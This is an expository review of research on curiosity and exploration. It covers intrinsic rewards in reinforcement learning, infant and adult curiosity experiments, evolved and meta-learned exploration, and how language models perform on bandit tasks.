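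Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that an agent rewarded for empowerment might become obsessed with flipping a switch that has many settings, and compares this to people getting hooked on computer games. He suggests limiting the agent's energy so that it has to leave the switch to recharge. Empowerment resembles curiosity less than the other rewards do, because an agent can keep earning it in a place it already understands completely.

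### How an agent can maximise its reward and miss information

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) asks how much an agent would learn if it maximised such rewards perfectly. It describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off a display. Play leaves the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. The display shows a random colour and a digit that depends on which button the agent presses. The agent already knows these rules, so it can't learn anything from the display.

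To compare the two modes, Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent's records from one would be enough to simulate the records it would have got from the other. An agent that inspected can simulate play by copying the alarm signals and generating the digits and colours from the known rules. An agent that played can't simulate inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. Inspection therefore provides strictly more information. But several rewards favour play:

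- A count-based bonus pays for rarely seen observations, and the display provides more variety. If the agent adds up its bonuses over at least 64 steps, the best policy always skips inspection.
- A reward for surprising observations pays for the random colours, much as a noisy television does.
- Empowerment pays for control over the digit, which the agent loses if it inspects.

Information gain does better. If there is a deadline, or if the agent values later rewards less, the best policy always inspects. The reward fails only if there is no deadline and the agent values information equally whenever it arrives. Viteri and colleagues give the agent an even chance that the alarm never rings, a quarter that it rings at the first opportunity, an eighth that it rings at the second, and so on, for a total of 2 bits of uncertainty. After ten silent opportunities, the chance that the alarm will still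 ring is only 1 in 1,025, so waiting eventually earns almost all of the 2 bits. Inspection earns the same total sooner. An agent that doesn't care when it learns is therefore indifferent between inspecting and waiting and may skip inspection, though it will then never be certain that the alarm won't ring.

This failure can occur only if there are infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, total information gain always rewards a policy that explores strictly better. They prove the same for some infinite sets of worlds under further conditions.

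The way a reward measures changes in belief also affects what an agent chooses to learn. Suppose an agent can learn four independent yes-or-no facts at once, or only three of them, one at a time. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 equally likely combinations of answers, learning all four facts at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 each, for a total of 3. The agent would therefore choose to learn fewer facts, because it is rewarded more for several separate changes in belief than for one larger change.

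Rewarding compression progress can fail too. In another of their examples, one button reveals an unknown fact about the world and the other gives a random bit. Whichever button the agent presses, the machine then repeats the resulting bit forever. Both histories contain the same regularity, so a compressor with no information about which button reveals the fact can save as many bits on one history as on the other. An agent could therefore maximise its reward by pressing the button that gives the random bit.

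These results are about perfect maximisers, not agents that have to learn what earns reward, and the rewards may work well in other environments. The results show that a curiosity drive can conflict with useful information-seeking. Suppose the agent later had to decide whether to pay for protection against the alarm. An agent that cared only about making that decision well would inspect, because inspecting would help it decide, while one with a strong enough bonus for variety would play with the display. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. Any usable drive may therefore have to be a rule that works only in some environments.

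### Which formula infants and adults follow

These rewards predict different behavior in people. An infant who liked surprise for its own sake would watch the least predictable events longest. To test this, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants, mostly seven or eight months old, animations in which a box repeatedly opened to reveal either a toy or nothing. The chance of a toy varied from 0 to 100% between animations. An eye tracker ended each animation when the infant looked away for one second. A statistical model that learned from the same events estimated how unexpected each one was.

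The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely to at about 1.25 bits of surprise, which corresponds to a probability of about 42%. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* notes that children are also least likely to turn away from information of medium complexity, and that adults prefer images of medium complexity.

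This is evidence against a simple reward for prediction error, but weaker evidence for learning progress, because Kidd and colleagues measured how surprising the events were, not whether the infants' predictions improved. A learner like the one in their model also changes its beliefs most after the least expected events, so a reward for changes in belief would make those events attractive too. Kidd and colleagues suggest two reasons infants may avoid very surprising events, of which only the first is close to learning progress: the events may seem unlearnable, or they may take too much effort to remember.

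Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested learning progress more directly. In an online game, 382 adults chose among four families of monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answers were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, people had 250 rounds to divide among the families as they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and the other 186 simply to play whatever they wished. This is how the two groups spent their rounds:

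| Family | Preparing for a test | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 21% | 33% |
| Same kind of rule, with a distracting feature | 19% | 21% |
| Hardest rule | 23% | 22% |
| No rule | 37% | 23% |

In the free group, 52 of the 186 people mastered all three rules without being asked to learn, compared with 88 of the 196 who were preparing for a test. Ten and colleagues found that the mathematical models that best fitted people's choices included learning progress. People also used their success rate to avoid families that were too easy.

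An agent that followed only learning progress should soon have abandoned the random family, but the people preparing for a test spent more time on it than on any other. They may have assumed that a test would have answers and taken their failure as a sign to try harder. In that case they were following an expectation of progress, which can persist even when no progress comes. Or difficulty may attract people even when they aren't improving. Judging by the models, learning progress helped steer people away from the random family, but other motives were evidently stronger for this group.

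*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and Mars, describes another experiment, in which people moved freely between environments that each showed a noisy but learnable sequence of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more learning progress there. When they left, they preferred environments where they expected to learn more, but how new an environment looked also influenced their choice.

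In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave people a multi-step task in which they searched for money. People explored too much, and new parts of the environment distracted them even when exploring didn't help. In the model fitted to this behaviour, how strongly novelty attracted people depended on how optimistic they were about finding a larger reward. So people may explore new places partly out of a misplaced hope for more money.

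*Novelty is not surprise* reports a related result from a task in which people knew there was a reward but not how to reach it. A preference for places they had rarely visited explained their choices better than a preference for surprising or uncertain outcomes. However, visiting new places is a sensible way to look for a hidden goal, and the paper acknowledges that people might seek uncertainty instead if asked to draw an accurate map.

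### Whether compression progress explains curiosity, art and science

Schmidhuber's theory fits science best. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that replaces separate descriptions of many falling objects, and Einstein's theory accounts for deviations that Newton's left unexplained. On Schmidhuber's account, a physicist designs experiments to produce data that a new law will compress. An artist or comedian similarly combines familiar things so that a previously unnoticed connection makes the whole simpler to describe than the parts separately. Listeners get bored with a song they have just heard ten times and dislike one whose structure they can't follow. Schmidhuber also recalls learning to juggle and seeing himself grin in the mirror whenever he improved.

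Most of these examples fit the theory but don't test it. Schmidhuber proposed a better test, in which people learn to predict sequences and rate how rewarding it feels. The reward should be highest when their predictions are improving fastest, and disappear when the predictions become perfect or stop improving. Ten and colleagues came close to this test, but they analysed which activities people chose, not how much people enjoyed improving. Their results support learning progress as one motive among several, but don't show that people compress their whole history of experience or that the pleasure of art comes from doing so.

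The experiments on advance information are a more serious problem for the theory. The monkeys that preferred early news about a drink already knew what the signals meant. Each new signal told them about the next drink but didn't improve their understanding of how the signals worked, so it should have produced little or no compression progress. Information gain fits better, because each signal removed up to one bit of uncertainty about the next drink. Compression progress may explain why people enjoy finding a pattern, but it doesn't explain why someone may badly want to know the answer to a trivia question, which reveals no general rule.

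Counting bits also ignores what the information is about. Noticing that ten thousand invoices all use one of three postcodes saves many bits, but few people would find it thrilling. A discovery about a friend's love life might interest them far more, even if it saves very few bits. Schmidhuber could reply that people care about their friends for other reasons, and he does set aside pleasures that come from outside rewards, such as a song that recalls a first kiss. But if other motives can account for every case that doesn't fit, the theory explains less of human curiosity than he claims.

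Human curiosity therefore looks more like a set of simple rules than the maximisation of one quantity. People tend to try what is new, keep practising what they are getting better at, and want to know what is about to happen. Natural selection could have favoured each tendency for a different reason, and another species might have only some of them. A goldfish with no preference for advance information about food could still be attracted to a new object in its tank.

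## Simulations in which only success is selected

To test whether selection would produce a curiosity drive, researchers run one process inside another. In the inner process, an agent learns in a simulated world. The outer process compares many such agents, or many lifetimes of one agent, and makes changes that lead to more success. In the purest version, the outer process measures only success, such as how much food an agent eats, and gives no credit for exploring. If the agents explore anyway, selecting for success alone was enough to produce exploration.

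*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) surveys systems in which the outer process imitates evolution. Some adjust only how random an agent's choices are, which changes how much it explores without making it curious. An outer process can also create a drive by setting what the agent finds rewarding, or it can leave the reward unchanged and train a network until its policy includes exploring.

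### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which rewards evolution should give an animal that learns. They developed a framework that Singh, Lewis and Barto had set out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Let $r$ be a reward function, $E$ an environment the agent might be born into, and $h$ everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from $r$ in $E$. If $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life, the optimal reward function is

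$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

To find the best reward function, the outer process picks one, lets agents learn from it in many environments, averages their fitness, and then tries another. The obvious candidate is fitness itself. For example, an agent whose fitness is the number of meals it eats would get a reward only for eating. The search includes this candidate, so the winner can't do worse than it. The experiments can show how much better another reward function does and what it rewards.

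In one experiment, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout each life, but the corners varied between lives. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat the food before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing on each step. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and which boxes were open.

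In one version of the experiment, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 on an ordinary step, −0.01 when it had just opened a box, and 0.3 or 0.5 for eating. Only the differences matter, so opening a box was worth 0.04 more than an ordinary step, roughly a tenth as much as a meal. The agent opened empty boxes for half its life, so when food appeared it already knew the way to both boxes. It then ran back and forth between them, while an agent with the best reward function based only on eating mostly waited beside one box. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

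This reward is for opening boxes, not for information, and it continues after the agent has nothing left to learn about them. It is closer to the pleasure that Harlow's monkeys may have taken in moving metal parts. The experiment also showed that an agent can explore without any such reward. Among reward functions that depended only on eating, the best gave a small negative reward for each hungry step. The agent's initial estimate of every action's value was close to zero, so the actions it tried while hungry soon had lower estimates than the untried ones, which led it to try everything.

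A second experiment tested something closer to curiosity. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors, each three squares long, for a worm at the end of one of them. It could see the worm only from the same square. Once the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could receive a reward for eating and a bonus of $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred, so it favors actions the bird hasn't taken recently in that place.

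The search arrived at weights of 0.15 for the eating reward and 0.99 for the bonus. Over 10,000 steps, birds with these weights ate an average of 409 worms, compared with 61 for birds that moved at random and about one for birds rewarded only for eating.

### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

The birds that wanted only food did so badly because they planned without any record of which corridors they had just checked. Each bird learned a model of its world, but the model was based only on the bird's current square and state. After finding a worm in one place, the bird expected worms there again and got stuck unless the bonus made it move on.

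A bird that remembered where it had looked would need fewer than ten steps per worm on average, and could eat over a thousand worms in its lifetime. The bonus therefore only partly made up for the bird's poor memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue more generally that well-designed internal rewards can help a limited agent perform better.

Time was the limit in the box experiment. Singh and colleagues explain that with a long enough life in an unchanging world, and a suitable learning method, the agent would eventually find the best behaviour from a reward given only for eating. But fitness depends on the whole life, including the time spent learning, so a reward that speeds up learning can be better even if it makes no difference in the end. They cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, that a creature that fully understood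 the world would do best to want only as many descendants as possible, but one without that understanding can do better if it also wants food and sex.

On this view, curiosity and hunger differ only in degree. Both reward something that tends to lead to reproduction, but food leads to it more directly. If animals need hunger because they can't work out how eating leads to descendants, they may well also need a drive to explore. This is a good argument for the middle claim, that successful agents seek information through a drive, but it applies only to learners with limitations that the drive can fix.

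The experiments are weaker evidence for this claim than they appear from the numbers, because Singh and colleagues chose the bonus themselves, expecting systematic exploration to help. The search found how strong the bonus should be, but could not have produced the bonus itself.

### Searching for curiosity rules

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, suspected that curiosity evolved because it leads young animals to experiences that are useful later in life. They searched through small programs that compute a curiosity reward, which gave the search much more freedom than adjusting a few weights. Each program had at most seven operations, such as training a neural network, storing recent observations or measuring the difference between two predictions. After they removed duplicates and programs that couldn't work, about 52,000 remained, and they tried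 26,000 of them, starting with those that looked most promising.

The best program used only five operations, and Alet and colleagues believe nobody had proposed it before. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from what the agent sees afterwards. It then compares the network's predictions before and after each move and gives a large reward when they differ. In effect, this rewards the agent for reaching situations in which it tends to act differently. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of this one.

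However, in this first search, Alet and colleagues scored each program by how many different squares of a simple room the agent visited in its lifetime, not by its success at a task. Finding a reward that makes agents explore is much less surprising when exploring earns a high score.

They brought in a task when they searched for a formula to combine the curiosity reward with the ordinary one, using a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. If $i$ is the curiosity reward, $r$ the task reward and $t/T$ the fraction of the agent's life that has passed, the winning formula was

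$$\hat r=\frac{(1+i-t/T)\,i+(t/T)\,r}{1+i}$$

At birth this equals $i$, so only curiosity drives the agent. At the end of the agent's life it is close to $r$, as long as $i$ is small. This resembles the long childhood that Gopnik describes, in which the young explore and adults use what they learned.

The programs also worked in very different worlds. Alet and colleagues tested the best 16 from the room on two simulated robots, one with four legs and one that hops. Agents with these programs did about as well as agents with curiosity rewards that people had designed, and clearly better than agents that received a constant or random number instead. But the researchers pooled the results for constants of 0, 1 and −1 with those for random numbers, so the comparison doesn't show how well an agent would have done with the task reward alone.

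That comparison is the main one in Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). He let four evolutionary algorithms adjust three extra rewards during an agent's training: one for making something change, one for novelty and one for being near the goal. The task reward stayed constant, and only success at the task counted as fitness. The novelty reward was the usual count bonus, $1/\sqrt{N}$. The algorithms could reduce any of the three rewards almost to zero, so this search, unlike Alet's, could have selected against curiosity.

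In all eight runs, on two tasks with keys and locked doors, novelty was the strongest of the three rewards early in training. The benefit was much less consistent. These are the average scores when Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba trained ten new agents with each evolved schedule:

| Rewards | Door and key | Corridor with three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Evolved by CMA-ES | 0.71 | 0.90 |
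| Evolved by xNES | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Evolved by DE | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Evolved by L-SHADE | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The improvements are small compared with the variation between agents, and he did not test their statistical significance. The agreement about novelty is also weaker than eight runs would suggest, because in the corridor task the algorithms made no progress after their first set of candidates and ended up with only two distinct schedules between them. The schedules in the two worst rows failed completely for seven of the ten new agents, probably because the search had tested each candidate on just one agent and picked schedules that happened to suit it. Natural selection is less prone to this problem because a gene has to work in many individuals.

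### Learning to explore without a drive

The outer process can also leave the reward unchanged and train the agent's policy over many related tasks, so that the agent learns how to learn within each new one. This is called meta-reinforcement learning. In 2016, two groups, led by Jane Wang and Yan Duan, introduced an influential version now known as RL². *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes it as ordinary reinforcement learning applied to a network whose memory lasts from one attempt to the next.

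Suppose each task is a new row of slot machines, and the network gets 100 pulls. After each pull, it receives a record of which lever it chose and how much that lever paid. After the 100 pulls, training adjusts the network's connections so that choices that led to a high total become more likely. Then the network gets another row, in which a different lever is best.

The network can't memorise the best lever, because it changes from row to row. It can only learn a strategy that works for most rows, and a good one is to try several levers, remember their rewards and settle on the best. Training on total reward can therefore produce exploration even though no pull earns a bonus for being informative. Within a row, only the contents of the memory change, so the exploration strategy must already be in the network's fixed connections. In Norman and Clune's experiments, RL² learned to sample levers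 much as specialised methods such as Thompson sampling do, provided that trying them didn't mean giving up reward early on.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried to identify what such training needs. They proposed three conditions:

- Recurring structure: the agent meets the same task several times, so what it learns early remains useful.
- Memory: the agent can keep and use what happened in earlier attempts.
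- Long-horizon credit: training gives an action credit for rewards it makes possible in later attempts.

The researchers trained a language model with three billion parameters to estimate the value of each action in two kinds of task. In one, the agent chose between three levers that each paid out with a fixed probability. In the other, it crossed a small frozen lake with holes in the ice and got more reward for reaching a goal in fewer steps. The researchers then weakened each condition in turn. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the average for an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the best strategy from the start.

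| Training conditions | Three levers | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions met | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New task after every attempt | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory cut from 1,024 to 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory cut to 32 tokens | −0.05 | – |
| No credit for later attempts | about the same | 0.41 |

With all three conditions met, the agent did better on the levers than Thompson sampling, which scored 0.61. Recurring structure and memory were both essential. Long-horizon credit was unnecessary for the levers but helped on the lake, where an agent must take many correct steps before it learns anything about the goal.

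The scores are an imperfect measure of exploration. If the task changes after every attempt, nothing an agent finds out helps it later, so even an agent that explores all the time will score about zero. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.07 under that condition. An agent without enough memory can't benefit from what it discovers either. The results therefore show that exploration has no benefit without these conditions, but they don't directly show that the agents stopped exploring. Rentschler and Roberts could have tested that by counting how often the agents tried unfamiliar levers.

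Surprisingly, an agent explored even when training gave it no credit for later attempts. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that it accidentally did something like Thompson sampling. When the agent has little experience of the levers, its estimates of their value vary almost at random with the details of what is in its memory. It takes whichever lever looks best at that moment, so it tries several. As evidence builds up, its estimates and choices settle. Rentschler and Roberts measured this change from varied to consistent choices, but acknowledge that their explanation is not established.

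If this is right, the agent explores without having a curiosity drive or calculating the value of information, because it never learned in training that information has a later use. Like Thompson sampling, it might still try an uncertain lever on its last pull.

### How success can teach an agent not to explore

Training on total reward can also lead an agent to stop exploring before it has learned to explore well. Norman and Clune attribute this to the reward lost in early trials. An untrained network that happens to find a good lever doesn't reliably return to it, so it loses reward by exploring without getting the benefit. Training then discourages exploration, and the network never gets the practice it needs to learn to use what it finds.

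The earlier choice between a sure 0.5 and an unknown option, worth 0.9 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0.1, shows how large this problem can be. With ten choices, an agent that never explores gets 5. Suppose that another agent tries the unknown option once and afterwards picks the better option with probability $q$ on each choice. Its expected total is

$$0.42+9\,(0.26+0.4q)$$

If it uses the information perfectly ($q=1$), it gets 6.36. If it chooses between the options at random ($q=0.5$), it gets 4.56, which is worse than never exploring. Exploring raises the total only when $q$ is above about 0.62. A longer life hardly lowers this threshold, which never falls below 0.6. An agent that starts by choosing at random therefore has to become considerably better at using information before training will favour gathering it.

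Norman and Clune found this failure in a similar task. One lever always gave a reward of 0.5. The other levers' rewards averaged zero, although some levers were much better. Over 100 pulls, Thompson sampling earned 123. Four of the five networks trained with RL² learned to pull the safe lever every time and earned exactly 50, and training for longer did not help. When the researchers cut the safe lever's reward to zero and left the others unchanged, RL² did well. So the network could learn to explore, but a decent safe option stopped it.

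The same pattern appeared in a dark room where the agent couldn't see its surroundings and stepping on a hidden object gave it between −4 and 2 points. Only a third of the objects were good, so the first visit to an object lost the agent 1 point on average. Returning to the good ones gained about a third of a point per object found in each later round, so searching was worthwhile only if the agent reliably returned to them more than three times. Networks trained with RL² learned to hardly move. In a maze with similar penalties, they turned on the spot.

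Adding a novelty bonus wasn't enough to solve the problem. HyperX, one of the methods Norman and Clune tested, gives the network a bonus for novelty that fades over training. In the dark room, it moved around more than RL² did, mostly over ground it had already covered, and then failed to use what it found. Its final score was slightly negative.

Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. Training rewards the exploring policy when the exploiting policy then does better than before, and ignores the exploring policy's own losses. After training, the agent explores for a fixed number of rounds and then exploits. It earned 128 on the levers and ten times as much as RL² in the dark room. But the method works because the researchers reward useful exploration separately, so the exploration doesn't result from selecting for total success. Norman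 and Clune also warn that a policy that ignores its losses could be dangerous outside a simulation.

Exploration can fail to develop even when it carries no penalty. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem. They imagine a robot chef that can look around a new kitchen before it has to cook. Finding the ingredients improves the meal only if the robot knows how to cook with them, but it can't learn to cook without finding them. If it finds the flour but then burns the cake, training may make it less likely to look for flour again.

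Their method, DREAM, gives each training kitchen an identifying number. The robot first learns to cook using the number to tell where everything is, so it doesn't have to search. Training removes information about the kitchen that cooking doesn't require. The robot then learns to explore in a way that recovers the remaining information, because it won't be given a number in a new kitchen. Liu and colleagues report 90% higher returns than earlier methods on difficult tasks, including navigating three-dimensional scenes.

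The general solution is to let the agent learn to use information before it has to seek it. Rentschler and Roberts did this, though not as a deliberate remedy, by training their agent on records of random actions. The agent could therefore learn what to do with a good lever no matter how rarely it would have chosen to look for one. Animals may have had a similar start. A species could evolve the ability to eat a fruit it found by chance long before it evolved a tendency to search for that fruit, and parents who feed their young make early mistakes less harmful.

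### When selection builds a drive and when it builds a policy

Selection for success can produce a drive to explore or a policy that explores without one. A drive is most useful to a learner whose memory is too poor or life too short to discover for itself the benefits of exploring. It also suits lineages whose members face very different environments. The best rule that Alet and colleagues found has only five operations, yet it worked for a legged robot after they had selected it in an image-based simulation of a room. A rule this simple would need few genes to pass on, although a brain would still have to carry it out.

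A policy without a drive is more likely when the agent has a good memory, has trained on many tasks like the one it faces, and doesn't lose much by trying things early. The agent can then be much more selective about what it investigates. Liu and colleagues' agent can learn a new task in two attempts because earlier training taught it what kind of information to look for, while an agent that starts from scratch with a novelty bonus may need millions of attempts.

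In 2020, Alet and colleagues considered policies of this kind limited because they had worked only across very similar tasks, such as different mazes. Norman and Clune cite a later agent, AdA, that adapts to complicated unfamiliar tasks about as well as people do. However, its developers noted that it always maximised its reward in the current attempt, so it may not be able to sacrifice immediate reward to learn.

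In all of these studies, the researchers decided in advance whether the outer process could build a drive or a policy. Alet and colleagues' programs could express little except curiosity rules, and Rentschler and Roberts kept the reward fixed. The researchers also designed the worlds. Singh and colleagues, for example, set the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would bring more food than waiting beside one.

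A better test would let the same outer process adjust both an agent's memory and its rewards, in worlds that differ in how long agents live and how much mistakes harm them. If the middle claim holds for successful agents in general, a drive should appear even in agents with plenty of memory, but if a drive only makes up for an agent's limits, it should weaken as memory improves.

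## What language models get from pretraining

The agents in those simulations learned from the results of their own choices. A language model starts by learning to predict text that other people wrote. If $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the successive pieces of a text from a fixed collection $D$, and $\theta$ stands for the strengths of the network's connections, pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

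Reinforcement learning adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the average reward $R(h)$ over the histories $h$ that the agent's own policy $\pi_\theta$ produces:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi_\theta}\,[R(h)]$$

In the second formula, $\theta$ affects what the agent experiences, so a change that makes the agent look in a useful place can raise its score. In the first, the collection of texts stays the same whatever the model predicts. A model that does badly on texts about beetles has no way to get more of them. Because the model never chooses what to read, next-word prediction doesn't directly reward seeking information.

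A language model might learn how to seek information from its pretraining text, which includes people asking for directions, testing programs and running experiments. A model that has to predict what follows "the program crashed again, so I" will do better if it has learned what programmers usually check next. If somebody later connects the model to a computer, it may carry out that check itself.

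### What a passive learner can pick up

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument precise. Suppose a network imitates records of an expert who first changes each variable in a system to see what it affects, and then uses the results to reach a goal. The first phase is easy to copy because it is a fixed routine. Once the network has carried out this routine on an unfamiliar system, it has the information it needs to reach the goal there too.

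One test used five variables, A to E, linked by cause and effect. D had no effect on E in any of the training records, but changing D was the best way to raise E in the test. The network discovered this by experimenting and earned close to the maximum reward. A harder version had ten variables, with a cue marking the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

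The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system can't learn to reason about actions and experiments from observed data alone. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a text collection isn't purely observational. A scientific paper gives readers the results of interventions that other people made.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining, on a game described in words. The objects in the game differed in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these features determined which object brought a reward. The model could change an object to make it unique in one feature, then find out whether that object brought the reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the third mattered, if the examples included explanations or step-by-step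 reasoning.

This is good evidence that pretraining can give a model the ability to experiment, but much weaker evidence that it gives a model the inclination, because the prompt showed how to experiment and the game then prompted the model to choose an experiment.

### Learning to explore from recorded histories

Networks trained on specially made records explore without a demonstration in the prompt. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, saved the complete learning histories of reinforcement learning programs, from their clumsy first attempts to their last, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the history before it.

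One set of histories came from an algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB), which plays slot machines by being optimistic about whatever it has seldom tried. In a common version, it picks the lever with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the lever's average reward so far, $n_a$ the number of times the algorithm has pulled it and $t$ the total number of pulls. After 100 pulls, a lever with an average of 0.6 from 50 pulls scores 1.03, while one with an average of 0.4 from 5 pulls scores 1.76, so the algorithm tries the second lever again.

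The good levers were mostly odd-numbered in training but mostly even-numbered in the test. The transformer found them nearly as well as UCB did, although its connections no longer changed. In another task, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. It had seen fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements, and it became nearly optimal on arrangements that were mostly new to it.

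A transformer trained only on expert runs failed to explore in most of these environments. An expert that already knows where the key is walks straight to it, so its records contain no searching to imitate. The network also needed a context (the recent history it can take into account) covering two to four attempts to learn nearly optimal behaviour.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from optimal actions instead. It is trained to predict the best action from a record of some interactions with a task, and the researchers know the best action because they built the task. If the network takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best, it is doing Thompson sampling. Always taking the action most likely to be best could make it settle on one option without trying the others. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025)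 reports that the standard version explores too little, and adds a training signal based on errors in predicting reward.

A learning history records every action and its result, including the failures, whereas in ordinary text people usually write up what they found and leave out most of the search. Much published writing is therefore closer to the expert runs that failed to teach exploration, though forum threads about broken software are an exception. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that researchers may have to train thousands of reinforcement learning programs to get enough suitable histories. Even then, histories from tasks that never change may not teach a network to notice when a task does change, according to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026).

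### How language models play slot machines

To test whether general-purpose language models explore, researchers have given them bandit problems, which involve choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The prompt describes the game and what has happened so far, and the model names its next choice.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, ran an early set of these tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main game, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the plainest prompt, in more than 60% of runs, GPT-4 never chose the best button again after the early rounds. In other setups, models made the opposite mistake and kept choosing all the buttons about equally often.

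The only setup that worked was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that it should balance exploring and exploiting, told it to reason step by step, and listed each button's average payout and how often GPT-4 had tried it. With this prompt, GPT-4 did about as well as Thompson sampling. The same setup failed without the list, so GPT-4 could apparently decide what to try next only if another program kept track of its past results.

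Newer models can do better. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a summary of this kind and named the options with either random strings such as "f4tjo5" or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The words matched the true ranking in one condition, while in another "Highest" and "Lowest" were swapped. In the table, 0 means a model always chose the best option and 1 means it always chose the worst.

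| Player | Random strings | Accurate names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | – | – |

When the options were named with random strings, two of the three models came close to UCB. The game was easy because each option always gave the same reward, so trying each one once was enough. But misleading names kept Qwen and OLMo mostly on the worst option. These models' learned associations with words seem to have worked like an animal's inherited fears, which spare it unnecessary exploration but also keep it from discovering when a fear is wrong. The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models have a prior toward positive rewards, so they treat −25 as a poor score even when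 it is the best available.

Other models settle on one choice even without misleading names. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), people divided their choices evenly between two equally good options. DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 almost always started with the same one, and at their least random settings they switched after only 3 to 9% of unrewarded choices. Sticking with one option lost them nothing in this game, but a player that rarely tries the other option can't know that. *Failing to Explore* (2026) used tasks in which sticking with one option does lose reward, and simple programs that explored first and exploited later beat the models on every task.

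A score on a bandit task reflects both how well a player chooses informative options and how well it interprets the results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues separated these two abilities in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026). One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then named the one it thought was biased. Each press gave the player evidence but no reward. The best possible success rate was about 68%, and Guiomar and colleagues calculated how much of each player's shortfall came from poor button presses and how much from a poor final answer.

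The 46 people lost 1.5 percentage points through their presses and 5.8 through their answers, whereas GPT-5 with extended reasoning lost 6.4 through its presses and 1.9 through its answers. Every model chose its evidence less well than people did, although the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. Across eight models, extended reasoning recovered 10.9 points in the final answers but only 3.0 in the presses. Pretraining gives models much more practice at drawing conclusions from evidence than at choosing it, so we would expect this pattern.

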